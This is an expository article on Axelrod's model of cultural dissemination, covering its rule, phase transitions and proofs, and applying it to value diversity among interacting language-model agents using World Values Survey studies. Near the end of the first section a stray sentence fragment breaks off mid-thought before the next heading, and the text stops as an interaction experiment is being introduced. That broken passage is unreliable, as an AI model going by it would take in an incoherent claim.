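# Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination and the diversity of values among interacting AI agents

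## Axelrod's model and what its parts correspond to in AI agents

Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination is a computer simulation of how people take on each other's habits and opinions. The political scientist Robert Axelrod built it to study why differences persist even though people who interact tend to become more alike in their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour. Axelrod (1997) argued in *The Dissemination of Culture* that this convergence can stop before everyone is alike, because neighbours who grow alike may at the same time lose what they had in common with other neighbours, and two groups with nothing in common stop influencing each other.

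In the article, which he reprinted in his book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod lists seven explanations that social scientists already had for lasting differences, among them groups that set themselves apart on purpose, fashions, random drift and geographic isolation. He meant his own to complement them. It adds homophily, the tendency to interact more with those who are similar. Simpler models of imitation leave this out. *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited* (2010) uses one of these as a comparison, the voter model, in which agents influence each other regardless of similarity. Without the similarity condition, the population in Axelrod's own model always ends up uniform, according to Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2018) in *Cultural transmission and optimization dynamics*.

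The puzzle now has a counterpart in AI. Programs that run on large language models work in teams, read each other's messages and build on each other's text. If reading leads to imitation, such a population could settle on a single set of values, or it could keep several. Axelrod saw both good and bad in a common culture. It makes communication easier and prevents needless conflict, but the wisdom of the cultures that disappear is lost. Among AI agents, uniform values can push out minority views and make failures correlated. An agent that checks another's work is of little use if both misjudge the same risk in the same way. But all agents should share some values, such as honesty, so whether convergence is welcome depends on which values converge.

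### The rule

The model consists of agents, which Axelrod thought of as villages, at fixed positions on a square grid. An agent's neighbours are the agents directly north, south, east and west of it, so an agent on an edge has three and an agent in a corner has two. Each agent has a culture, which is a list of F features, such as language or religion. On each feature, an agent has one of q possible traits. Axelrod's standard example has a hundred agents with F = 5 and q = 10, so a culture can be written as five digits, such as 82330. Every agent starts with a random trait on each feature.

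The measure of similarity is the overlap: the number of features on which two agents have the same trait, divided by F. It runs from 0, for agents with nothing in common, to 1, for identical agents. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent at random, and pick one of its neighbours at random.
2. Let the two interact with a probability equal to their overlap.
3. If they interact and are not already identical, pick at random one feature on which they differ, and give the first agent the neighbour's trait on that feature.

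*Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) describes a way to run the model without calculating the overlap. The program draws one feature at random and lets the two agents interact if they have the same trait on it. The chance of drawing a matching feature equals the overlap, so the agents interact with the probability the model requires. It matters which of the two agents changes. Axelrod changed the agent picked first because agents on the edge have fewer neighbours, and so would have fewer chances to change if the neighbour were the one that changed.

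Agents following the rule don't weigh reasons for adopting a trait. Traits have no content, none is better than another, and no agent tries to persuade anyone. A reviewer for the *American Political Science Review* complained that "no one makes choices." Axelrod deliberately left these things out to see how much imitation alone could explain.

### A worked example

In Axelrod's starting grid, agent A on the top edge has the culture 82330, and its neighbour to the south has 67730. They agree on the fourth and fifth features, so their overlap is 2/5. If the program picks A and then this neighbour, they interact with probability 0.4. Suppose they do, and the program picks the first feature. A replaces its 8 with a 6 and becomes 62330. The two now agree on three of five features, so the next time they meet they interact with probability 0.6. Each copy raises the overlap with the copied neighbour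 by 1/F, which makes the next copy more likely.

A also has a neighbour to the west, 87254, and one to the east, 17993. The table shows A's overlap with all three neighbours as A copies from its southern neighbour twice.

| | Culture of A | Overlap with south (67730) | Overlap with west (87254) | Overlap with east (17993) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 82330 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A copies the first feature from the south | 62330 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
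| A copies the second feature from the south | 67330 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At the start, the 8 in first place was the only trait that A shared with its western neighbour. A lost it by copying the 6, so their overlap fell to 0, and they cannot interact as long as neither changes. Axelrod (1995) notes this side effect in *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model*. A site that converges on one neighbour may well be diverging from others, although no step in the rule pushes agents apart.

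In the second copy, A took a 7 from the south, which is also the trait that its western and eastern neighbours have on the second feature. This one copy reopened a boundary that had closed and opened another that had been closed from the beginning. A closed boundary can therefore open while traits nearby are still changing, because a trait copied from elsewhere can give the two sides something in common.

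When an agent copies a trait from one neighbour, it can lose matches with its other neighbours, so the possible loss depends on how many it has. Klemm and colleagues studied agents on a line, where each has at most two neighbours. Copying always adds one shared feature with the neighbour copied from and changes the number shared with the other neighbour by at most one, so the total number of shared features on the line can never fall. On a grid, an agent in the interior has three neighbours besides the one it copies from. If it shared the discarded trait with all three, copying adds one match and removes three.

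### Where a run ends

A run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or has nothing in common. Identical neighbours can interact but have nothing left to copy, and neighbours with an overlap of 0 never interact. The population is then in an absorbing state, meaning that no further change is possible. If all agents share one culture, the outcome is a monoculture. Otherwise the grid divides into regions, which are connected sets of agents with identical cultures, and bordering regions have no traits in common.

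*Model 10*, an online tutorial on models of cultural evolution, gives an example of this. After 100,000 events on a grid of 100 agents, 97 have the culture 02696 and three on the eastern edge have 86932. The two strings differ in every position, so the majority can never influence the three agents.

If agents change only by copying, every run on a finite grid must end in an absorbing state. An appendix in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, derives this by treating the model as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present state. The number of states is finite, though it is 10 to the power of 500 for Axelrod's standard grid. The derivation also requires that the population can reach an absorbing state from any state.

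The population can reach an absorbing state through copying alone. By chance, any agent's neighbours may keep copying from it while it stays unchanged. Every neighbour that shares at least one trait with it can become identical to it, and the same can then happen to their neighbours, until the region borders only agents with which it has no traits in common. Another region can form in the same way around an agent outside the first. If the new region comes to border the old one and shares a trait with it, the old region can absorb the new one by further copying. Each absorption enlarges an older region, and a finite grid allows only a limited number of them. Once every agent belongs to such a region and no more absorptions are possible, the population is in an absorbing state.

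Such luck is extremely rare, but its probability is never zero. Because there are finitely many states, there is a number of events T and a probability p > 0 such that, from any state, the population reaches an absorbing state within T events with probability at least p. The chance that a run is still going after kT events is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

Every run therefore ends, but it can take a long time. Axelrod reports that a single run with 10,000 agents took about a billion events. Whether a run ends in one culture or several depends partly on chance and far more on F and q. *The consensus in the two-feature two-state one-dimensional Axelrod model revisited* (2015) contrasts Axelrod's model with most comparable models in physics, which have a state of continuing activity as well as frozen ones. Adding noise, meaning random changes of trait that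 do not come from copying, removes the guarantee that a run ends, because no arrangement is then final.

### Language models, prompts and contexts

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its many numerical settings, called weights, on an enormous body of writing until the program is good at predicting the next word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives to the model. The context is everything the model can draw on while it writes: the prompt, any standing instructions, the conversation so far, and documents it has looked up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the context in its *Glossary* for programmers as a "working memory", distinct from the text on which the model was trained.

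A language-model agent is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions, memory and conversation. The trained model is the agent's backbone, and many agents can share one. Agents with the same backbone differ because of the text in their contexts, such as a persona (an identity, culture or set of values that the prompt assigns).

When an agent talks to another agent, its context changes but its weights do not. What it seems to remember from one day to the next is usually text added to its context. In an example from Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a user mentions a preference on a Tuesday and Claude writes a note, which the software inserts into a new conversation on Thursday before the user's first message. *Memento-Skills* (2026) says that updating weights is costly and complex, so most agents run on frozen models, and whatever they learn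 after training has to reach them through their input. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes deployed agents in much the same way. This practice could change. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares updating the context with updating the weights of agents already in use, and its results favour developing the two together.

Unlike an agent on Axelrod's grid, a language-model agent with a frozen backbone keeps a tendency toward its earlier answer after changing it. When A copied a 6, it lost its 8, and nothing in A tended to restore it. A language-model agent that changes its answer after a conversation still has the weights that produced the first one. If the conversation is deleted, or a summary of it omits the relevant passage, the agent is likely to return to its first answer.

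### What corresponds to what

To apply the model to AI agents, we have to decide what each of its parts corresponds to. The table lists the matches that seem most natural and the assumptions behind each one.

| Axelrod's model | Language-model agents | Assumption to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A question about values | Questions can change one at a time |
| Trait | The agent's answer | The answer stays put unless something influences it |
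| Random start | Different personas or backbones | The agents really begin apart |
| Neighbour | An agent whose text enters the context | Influence comes from particular agents, through what they write |
| Interaction with probability equal to overlap | Taking up more from agents with similar answers | Agreement on some questions opens the way to influence on others |
| Copying | Changing an answer to the other agent's answer | The other agent's text caused the change |

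Johnson and Huckfeldt (2001), in *Persuasion and Political Heterogeneity within Networks of Political Communication*, treated features as positions on political issues. For values, existing survey questions can serve as the features. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) put 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, to groups of five agents with the personas of Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. If each question is a feature, then F, the number of features in Axelrod's model, is 223.

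The fit is loose in places. Axelrod gives every feature the same number of traits, while survey questions differ in how many answers they allow. His traits are also unordered labels, so 3 is no nearer to 4 than to 9, whereas many survey answers lie on a scale. If an agent at 3 reads an agent at 9 and moves to 4, it has moved closer, but their overlap in Axelrod's model is unchanged. Bounded confidence models, in which an agent ignores anyone whose opinion is further away than a fixed threshold, handle scales better, but they usually follow one opinion at a time.

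A harder problem is that people's answers to different questions are correlated. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts respondents to the World Values Survey by ten basic values, such as power and self-direction, and finds five recurring types. If one underlying attitude governs ten questions, an agent that adopts the attitude changes ten answers at once, and the overlap rises by 10/F instead of the 1/F that Axelrod's rule allows. Language models can't be assumed to have the same correlations as people. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows that a model can agree closely with people on average, question by question, and still not reproduce the relationships between their answers. The effective number of features for agents therefore has to be measured, not inferred from the number of questions.

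An agent in Axelrod's model keeps its culture forever if it meets nobody, but an AI model's answer to a value question can change from one run to the next, so it may not be a trait in Axelrod's sense. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten value questions to twelve models and measured how far each model's answers varied between repeated runs and between thirty wordings of the prompt. They divided the sum of these two spreads by the spread between models, so a result above 1 means that the noise exceeds the differences between models. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question (42%), and the highest was 5.56. A friendly or combative tone in the prompt moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on a standard map of world cultures, which is comparable to the distance between actual countries. Another, Qwen2.5-3B, barely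 moved. Two models refused so many questions that they could not be placed on the map, and Axelrod's model has no equivalent of a refusal.

Most of these models are small, and stronger ones may be steadier, though GPT-4o, one of the larger ones, exceeded the threshold on six of ten questions. The ratio also tests whether a question distinguishes between models, not whether one agent has changed its mind. Its numerator still applies directly to agents, because an agent asked the same question twice in different words may give two answers without any neighbour's influence. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) similarly reports that reversing the order of the options, or changing the required reply format, often shifted a model's answers by more than the real differences between human cultures.

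This instability makes copying hard to identify. If an agent reads another agent's opinion and then gives a new answer, it may have changed its answer only because it read something, whatever the text said. A sound experiment needs a comparison group of agents that read unrelated text of similar length, and it has to check which answers the agents switch to. An agent that switches at random among ten options lands on its neighbour's answer one time in nine, so only a rate above the comparison group's is evidence of imitation. *Do LLMs Have Values?* describes models whose answers swing when a question is uncertain but which resist deliberate correction. In a careless experiment the swings would pass for copying, while the resistance would make real copying rarer than in Axelrod's model, where every interaction between agents that differ ends in a copy.

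The line about contact is the one I would expect to fit worst if the report allowed such bets; in most

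## How the number of features and traits decides between one culture and many

Axelrod ran his model ten times with each combination of five, ten or fifteen features and five, ten or fifteen traits per feature. Each run used a grid of 10 by 10 agents, and he counted the regions left at the end. Axtell and colleagues printed the averages with their standard deviations, which measure how much the ten runs differed.

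| Mean number of final regions | q = 5 | q = 10 | q = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 5 | 1.0 | 3.2 ± 1.8 | 20.0 ± 10.1 |
| F = 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 ± 0.5 |
| F = 15 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 ± 0.4 |

In five of the nine combinations, every run ended in a monoculture. More traits per feature led to more regions, as most people would guess, but more features led to fewer regions. This seems surprising at first, because agents with more features can differ in more ways.

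The pattern in the table is solid, but the individual numbers are rough, because ten runs are few and the outcome varies a good deal by chance. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod also reports 100 runs with F = 5 and q = 10. The median was three regions, but 14% of the runs ended in one region and 10% in more than six. When Axtell and colleagues rebuilt the model inside Sugarscape, a larger simulation program, they got an average of 5.3 regions for this combination and 21.3 for F = 5 and q = 15. Neither differs from Axelrod's figure by more than chance would explain.

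### Why features and traits have opposite effects

Two neighbours can influence each other only if they have at least one trait in common. At the start, when all traits are random, they have the same trait on a given feature with probability 1/q, so they differ on all F features with probability (1 − 1/q)^F.

| Chance that two neighbours start with nothing in common | q = 5 | q = 10 | q = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
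| F = 5 | 33% | 59% | 71% |
| F = 10 | 11% | 35% | 50% |
| F = 15 | 4% | 21% | 36% |

These percentages put the nine combinations in the same order as Axelrod's counts. On average, the combination at 71% ended with 20 regions, the one at 59% with 3.2, the one at 50% with 1.4 and the one at 36% with 1.2. At 35% and below, every run ended in a monoculture.

Adding traits makes a match on any one feature less likely, while adding features gives two neighbours more chances to match somewhere. Adding features doesn't make neighbours more similar on average, because the expected overlap is 1/q for any F, which is 1/15 for every combination in the right-hand column. It spreads the similarity over more pairs. With F = 5 and q = 15, only 29% of neighbouring pairs share anything, and those pairs have an overlap of at least 0.2. With F = 15, 64% of pairs share something, though often just one feature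 in fifteen. Because the model has no time limit, a small overlap only delays the first interaction, but an overlap of 0 prevents it unless one of the pair first copies a matching trait from another neighbour.

With F = 5 and q = 15, the chance that an agent away from the edge starts with nothing in common with any of its four neighbours is 0.71 to the fourth power, or about 25%. With F = 15 it is under 2%.

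Extra features also make existing links harder to break. Pinto and Balenzuela (2020), in *Erdős-Rényi phase transition in the Axelrod model on complete graphs*, point out that two agents who share a trait can lose contact only if one of them copies from a third agent. If they agree on many features, such copying would have to end their agreement on every one, and the chance of that falls towards zero as F grows.

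### The effect of grid size

Axelrod next fixed F = 5 and q = 15, the combination with the most regions, and varied the size of the grid. The average number of regions rose at first, to about 23 on a grid of 12 by 12, and then fell, although one would expect a larger territory to hold more cultures. It was about 16 on a grid of 20 by 20, six on 50 by 50 and two on 100 by 100. Axelrod ran the two largest sizes ten times each and the others forty times each.

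This surprised Axelrod enough that he looked for an error. He joined opposite edges of the grid, and the rise and fall remained, so the edges were not the cause. Axtell and colleagues found the same pattern with their separate program, Sugarscape, although at first they got only 9 regions on the 20 by 20 grid. Sugarscape gave every agent one turn per round, while Axelrod's program picked an agent at random each time, so some agents acted several times before others acted once. The difference disappeared after Axtell and colleagues switched to random picking, which shows that the order of turns can affect how much variety survives.

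According to Axelrod, small grids have no room for many regions, while large grids take so long to settle that most boundaries dissolve. He calls a set of agents a cultural zone if each has something in common with a neighbour in the set, so that influence can still pass through it. As long as the cultures within a zone differ, traits keep moving around inside it, and any of them may reopen a closed boundary, as in the worked example. Runs took about 10,000 events per agent to stop on a 32 by 32 grid, about 25,900 on 50 by 50, and more than 100,000 on 100 by 100. In one 100 by 100 run, the number of zones soon fell to two, one of them a single agent. The other 9,999 agents then took more than four times as long again to settle on one culture.

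Within a zone, larger regions tend to absorb smaller ones, although no trait is better than another. Axelrod illustrates this with six agents on a line, four with the culture 11111 and two with 11112. Change can happen only at the boundary between the two cultures, which moves one place at a time in either direction. If both directions are equally likely at every step, the majority culture takes over with probability 4/6, because the boundary starts closer to the minority's end.

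There is little evidence from real cultures. Axelrod found one relevant study, of the Solomon Islands, where larger islands had more languages, about one more for every 190 square miles above the first 100. He notes that languages on large islands tend to drift apart and that large islands have more varied environments. His model includes neither factor.

### The phase transition

To physicists, these results resembled a change of state in matter, such as water freezing at a particular temperature rather than hardening gradually as it cools. Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani (2000), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence*, looked for a similar threshold in Axelrod's model by simulating grids of up to 150 by 150 agents with two to ten features.

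Physicists locate a phase transition using an order parameter, a quantity that differs clearly between the two states. Castellano and colleagues used the share of the grid that the largest region occupies at the end. This share is near 1 if one culture has taken over and near 0 if the grid has broken into many small regions. *Diversity in Axelrod's social adaptation model* (2025) mentions another common measure, the number of regions divided by the number of agents.

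The largest region's share of the grid dropped sharply at a critical value of q, written q_c, from most of the grid to a small part of it. The drop became steeper as the grid grew, which indicates a true threshold. With three or more features, the largest region changes abruptly from filling nearly the whole grid just below q_c to being small just above it. With two features, its share shrinks smoothly to zero as q approaches q_c from below.

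The sizes of the regions near the threshold explain this difference. The frequency of regions with s agents falls roughly as s^(−τ). For F = 2, Castellano and colleagues measured τ ≈ 1.6. Because this is below 2, the average region size grows without limit as q falls towards the threshold, so a dominant region can emerge gradually. For F > 2, they measured τ ≈ 2.6. The average size then stays finite, so the grid consists of a huge number of small regions right up to the threshold, and the dominant region has to appear all at once.

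For F = 10, Castellano and colleagues put q_c at about 300. This number is not comparable with the q in Axelrod's table, because they drew traits from a Poisson distribution with mean q instead of making q traits equally likely. This let them vary q continuously, but it made traits near the mean much more common than others. With a mean of 300, two agents have the same trait on a feature about 1.6% of the time, as they would with about 61 equally likely traits.

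Barbosa and Fontanari (2009), in *Culture-area relation in Axelrod's model for culture dissemination*, kept Axelrod's assumption that all traits are equally likely and averaged at least a thousand runs for each data point. For F = 3 they found the threshold at q = 16. This is far below the 300 found by Castellano and colleagues, but the share of neighbouring pairs that start with at least one trait in common is similar at the two thresholds, at 18% and about 15% respectively. Pinto and Balenzuela show that this agreement holds more generally. When they plotted the size of the largest region on a grid against this starting share, the curves for different numbers of features coincided. If 18% also marks the threshold for F = 5, then q_c is about 26 there.

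The threshold also explains part of the puzzle about grid size. Barbosa and Fontanari counted distinct cultures on grids of different sizes and found that the number rises and then falls only when F is at least 3 and q is below q_c. At or above q_c, the number keeps rising with grid size until all q^F possible cultures are present. With two features it never falls, and from q = 4 upwards all possible cultures survive on a large enough grid. Because q_c increases with F, all nine combinations in Axelrod's table lie below their thresholds, so the variety in the table is due to the small grid. Even the combination that produced 20 regions would end with a single dominant culture on a large enough grid, and Axelrod's runs with 10,000 agents came close to that.

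Barbosa and Fontanari doubt that the fall in numbers has the kind of first-principles explanation Axelrod wanted, because nobody has an intuitive reason why the threshold lies where it does or why the model behaves differently with two features. Axelrod's account of settling times describes what happens below the threshold but does not predict the threshold's value, q_c. Castellano and colleagues also found that, below the threshold, the time to freeze grows in proportion to the number of agents. Above the threshold, the time to freeze does not depend on the size of the grid.

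Castellano and colleagues found that, for a wide range of intermediate values of q, the share of neighbouring pairs that could still change fell almost to zero early in the run, rose to a new peak, and then began its slow final decline. A population in which hardly anything is changing may therefore still have most of its convergence ahead of it.

### What has a proof

All the thresholds above come from simulations, and proofs exist mainly for agents on a line. *Ordering phase transition in the one-dimensional Axelrod model* (Vilone, Vespignani and Castellano) uses an approximation that ignores differences between places on the line. It predicts that, when all traits are equally likely, the line ends with one culture if q < F and many if q > F. With Poisson traits, the threshold grows roughly as the square of F, and with two features the line stays divided for every q above zero. The outcome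 therefore depends on how common each trait is as well as how many there are.

Nicolas Lanchier's *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited* proves parts of this picture. Its first theorem shows that on an infinite line with F = q = 2, the probability that any two given agents have different cultures tends to zero over time, so regions of shared culture grow without limit.

The proof sorts the four possible cultures into two groups, 11 with 22 and 12 with 21, so that cultures in the same group have nothing in common. Two neighbours can change each other only if they share exactly one trait, which means that they belong to different groups, and the one that copies joins the other's group. The groups therefore spread as opinions do in the voter model, in which similarity plays no part. On an infinite line, the voter model was already known to form ever larger blocks, while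 every agent keeps changing its opinion forever. Boundaries between the groups disappear as the blocks grow, and a frozen boundary between 11 and 22 cannot last because the agents beside it will change again. On a finite line the process can stop too early, which leaves a few very long regions with some short ones between them.

Lanchier's second theorem covers lines of any length with F < q and all cultures equally likely at the start. The expected number of final regions, divided by the length of the line, is at least

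(1 − 1/q)^F + (F/(q − F)) × [(1 − 1/q)^F − (1 − 1/q)].

If this value is above zero, the number of regions grows in proportion to the length of the line, so the average region stays short however many agents there are. For F = 5 and q = 15, the formula gives 0.60, so the average region has at most about 1.7 agents. On a grid of 10,000 agents, the same F and q left about two regions in total. Who is in contact with whom, the subject of a later section, can therefore reverse the outcome.

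The bound is useful only where it is positive, which for large F requires F to be below about 0.567 times q. The theorem does not cover values of F between that threshold and q, and the prediction that one culture wins whenever F > q remained a conjecture. For F = 2 and q = 3 the formula gives exactly zero, but Lanchier and Scarlatos (2013) proved in *Fixation in the one-dimensional Axelrod model* that every agent eventually stops changing in this case.

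### Starting cultures taken from real opinions

So far every agent has drawn each trait independently, but people's answers to different questions are correlated. *Signs of universality in the structure of culture* (2015) calls the final state "rather sensitive to the initial state" and cites simulations that ended differently when they began with survey answers instead of random traits.

Valori, Picciolo and colleagues (2011), in *Reconciling long-term cultural diversity and short-term collective social behavior*, ran such simulations. They took answers to 161 questions about science from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, and formed groups of 500 people, one from each of twelve countries and one from all of Europe. They compared three kinds of starting culture, made up of people's real answers, shuffled answers, or answers drawn at random. To shuffle the answers, they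 redistributed the answers to each question among the respondents, which keeps every answer as popular as before but breaks the connection between one person's answers.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between two random agents was 0.445. Between two Germans it was 0.295, because some answers are much more popular than others. Shuffling left this average unchanged but cut the standard deviation of the distances from 0.054 to 0.024. The real data had more pairs that were very close and more that were very far apart than the shuffled data.

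The real respondents also form something like a family tree, with tight groups inside looser groups. The distance between two people is roughly the height at which their branches meet. Distances that fit such a tree are called ultrametric. Valori and colleagues then ran a bounded confidence model in which anyone could influence anyone else within the threshold. When the model started from real answers, people converged within separate groups and much less between them. Variety survived at a level of influence strong enough for the population to also coordinate on a yes-or-no choice in the short term. With random answers, the population could keep its variety or coordinate, but not both.

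Stivala, Robins and colleagues (2014), in *Ultrametric distribution of culture vectors in an extended Axelrod model*, repeated the comparison with the European data and with the General Social Survey from the United States. They compared starting populations that had split into the same number of groups able to influence each other. Populations based on real answers again ended with the most cultures. The researchers then made artificial populations to find out which property was responsible. A tree-like structure was enough to preserve variety in a simple version of the model, but when agents could also move around and form social ties, variety lasted only if the distances between agents also varied widely. Agents generated as variants of a few cultural prototypes had both properties and behaved like the real respondents.

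Their figures suggest that the spread of distances may matter more than how tree-like the answers are. By their main measure, the real European answers were slightly less tree-like than the shuffled ones (0.316 against 0.344), yet they preserved more cultures, and the distances between them had nearly twice the standard deviation.

Under Axelrod's original rule, a single shared trait is enough for influence. The European respondents in the study by Stivala and colleagues had an average distance of 0.585 from one another, with a standard deviation of 0.076, so a pair with nothing in common (a distance of 1) would lie more than five standard deviations from the mean. Almost every pair could therefore influence each other from the start. Structured opinions protect variety only if people also ignore those who differ from them by more than some threshold short of complete disagreement.

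*Ultrametricity increases the predictability of cultural dynamics* (2017) reports that outcomes differ strongly between real, shuffled and random starting conditions but hardly at all between different samples of the same kind. A good description of how opinions are related may therefore be enough to forecast the outcome without a record of every individual.

### What to find out about AI agents

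If AI agents answered the 223 questions of *Beyond Alignment* independently, with ten equally likely answers to each, the probability that two agents share no answers would be 0.9^223, or about six in a hundred billion. On a grid, the population would need more than a thousand possible answers per question to stay divided. But suppose two independent attitudes, each with ten equally likely positions, determine all 223 answers, and different positions always lead to different answers. Then F is in effect 2, and two agents start with nothing in common 81% of the time. With F = 2 and q = 10, a large grid keeps every possible culture. The model can therefore make opposite predictions for the same questionnaire, depending on how the agents' answers are correlated.

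The number of options on a question is a poor estimate of q. If 80% of agents choose the same one of ten options, two agents agree at least 64% of the time, compared with 50% for two equally likely options. To estimate q, we need to measure how often agents give each answer.

We also need to know how the agents group together. Developers often create them from a few backbone models and personas, much as Stivala and colleagues built populations from prototypes. Agents with the same persona may start with answers very similar to each other's and very different from everyone else's. Whether such groups last depends on how different another agent must be before an agent stops adopting its answers, if it ever stops.

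Results from small groups don't carry over to large ones. Below the threshold, a hundred agents can freeze into twenty regions, while ten thousand agents with the same F and q end up almost uniform. A large population of AI agents could therefore converge, given enough time, even if a small team of the same agents still holds several sets of values after a few rounds of conversation.

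## Values in groups of language models before and after they interact

Two studies from 2026 measured how much the values of language-model agents vary before and after the agents interact. *Beyond Alignment* gave agents national identities and compared their answers to the World Values Survey. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave agents the profiles of individual respondents to the same survey and had them discuss social and economic questions. The results seem to conflict. In the first study, agents became more alike as soon as they saw each other's answers. In the second, few agents changed their values during the conversations, but more than half had not expressed their assigned values at the start.

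### Measuring value diversity

*Beyond Alignment* measures how far apart two agents are by comparing their answers to each question. The options form a scale, for example from 1 to 4. If x_k and y_k are the two agents' answers to question k, and Δ_k is the largest possible difference on that question, the distance between the agents is

d(x, y) = √(Σ (x_k − y_k)²) / √(Σ Δ_k²).

The distance is 0 for identical agents and 1 for agents at opposite ends of every scale. Pairwise diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents. Structural diversity is the average length of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the agents. The study multiplies both by 100.

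Suppose three agents answer two questions with four options each. A answers 1 and 1, B answers 1 and 2, and C answers 4 and 4. Answers can differ by at most 3 on each question, so each distance is divided by the largest possible distance, √18, or about 4.24. The distance is 1/4.24 = 0.24 between A and B, √13/4.24 = 0.85 between B and C, and 1 between A and C. Pairwise diversity is the average of all three distances multiplied by 100, or about 70. The two shortest links connect all three agents, so structural diversity is the average of 0.24 and 0.85 multiplied by 100, or about 54.

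The two measures can differ widely in large groups. If 100 agents form two camps of 50 at opposite ends of every scale, pairwise diversity is about 51, but structural diversity is about 1 because 98 of the 99 links join identical agents. Axelrod counted the number of cultures at the end of a run, which neither measure does.

Diversity can also fall without any change in overlap. If C's answers change from 4 and 4 to 3 and 3, pairwise diversity drops from 70 to 48, but C still has no answer in common with A or B. The formula also gives more weight to questions with longer scales. A question with ten options can add as much as 81 to the sum of squares, while one with four options can add at most 9.

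### Diversity before any interaction

In the main experiment in *Beyond Alignment*, the researchers assigned each of five agents a different country and prompted it to give answers typical of that country's culture. All five agents ran on the same language model, and each answered the questions alone. The researchers repeated this with 18 models from six families. For comparison, they calculated the same scores from the most common human answer to each question in each of the five countries.

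The human reference scored 44.07 on pairwise diversity. The most diverse group of agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.12, and the least diverse, on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 20.44. The average over all 18 backbone models was about 28.8. GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, below the older GPT-5 mini at 31.43, so newer models were not reliably more diverse. The gap from the human reference was larger on structural diversity, where the highest-scoring group reached 29.60 and the human reference 39.37.

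Country prompts may not move a model's answers far enough. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, placed a model's answers on a standard map of world cultures. When they asked the model to answer as a typical human, its answers fell among those of the Catholic European countries. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's position. If this happens with every persona, the agents end up closer together than the countries they represent.

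Some of the measured diversity is also random. *Beyond Alignment* estimated how much by giving all five agents the Chinese persona, so that any differences between them came from chance in how a model picks its answers. The main text gives scores from 6.98 to 15.21, while the detailed results for nine backbones range from 4.57 to 15.21 on the pairwise measure and from 3.83 to 14.28 on the structural one. Subtracting these scores from the totals would overcorrect, because independent differences add up as squares in the distance formula. Correcting for even the largest random score would reduce the best group's 36.12 only to √(36.12² − 15.21²), or about 32.8. The human reference contains little randomness of this kind, since each national answer summarises many respondents, so the true gap between the human reference and the agents is probably wider than the gap in raw scores.

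The study also measured alignment, meaning how close each agent's answers are to the most common ones in its own country. Across the 18 groups, alignment and diversity were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.12). Alignment doesn't guarantee diversity, because agents that all give an average of the five countries' answers may be fairly close to each country and still identical to one another. The group on Grok 3 was well aligned but had a diversity of only 25.18, while the most diverse group, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, was less well aligned. But with only 18 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Perfectly aligned agents would reproduce the human diversity score of 44.07, so the two measures must be related at that extreme.

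Mixing backbones increased diversity a little. The researchers scored all 18⁵ (about 1.89 million) ways of assigning the backbones to the five personas. The most diverse combination scored 1.65 points higher than the best single-backbone group, but still about six points below the human reference. Another combination scored 3.18 points higher in diversity and 1.21 higher in alignment than a comparable single-backbone group. The top score among so many combinations is probably partly due to luck, and some of the added diversity may reflect differences between the backbones rather than between the cultures.

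The variety gained by mixing models may not last once agents work together. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers teams of agents that reviewed code, job applications or scientific papers over several rounds. The agents' scores moved closer together from round to round, and teams with mixed models had much the same problems as the other teams. This is compatible with the gain from mixing in *Beyond Alignment*, because the agents there answered alone. Reviewers of the same code also have more reason to agree than people with different values.

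Choosing other countries did not close the gap either. With three recent backbones, the researchers tried all 11,628 possible groups of five from 19 countries. The best group scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the backbone, and most groups scored between 20 and 30. They then varied the number of agents from 2 to 19, each with a different nationality, and compared the most diverse group of each size with the most diverse set of real countries of that size. The gap was fairly small for small groups and widened as they added agents. These agents did not interact, so this effect differs from the convergence of large populations in Axelrod's model. The widening gap suggests that a model can distinguish a few very different countries but makes the values of many others too similar.

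A further experiment tested whether differences in diversity affect group decisions. Five agents voted on how to spend a public budget, choosing from 13 projects, such as security cameras, green energy and support for immigrants. Each agent voted 20 times and chose four projects each time, which gave 400 votes per group. The researchers compared the least and the most diverse groups of five nationalities on Claude Opus 4.7. The less diverse group concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the more diverse group spread its votes over many more. Results were similar with two other models. The two groups also consisted of different countries, so the particular countries may explain the result as well as diversity does. The agents voted independently, so the experiment doesn't test whether a diverse group would stay diverse after a debate.

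### Diversity after agents see each other's answers

In the interaction experiment in *Beyond Alignment*, the five agents answered the survey again over several rounds. Before answering a question, each agent saw the other four agents' answers to it from the previous round, labelled by culture. The researchers told each agent that it "may consider" these answers, but showed it no arguments. According to social identity theory in psychology, contact with outsiders can strengthen people's attachment to their own group, so the researchers asked whether seeing the others' answers would make the agents' own answers diverge.

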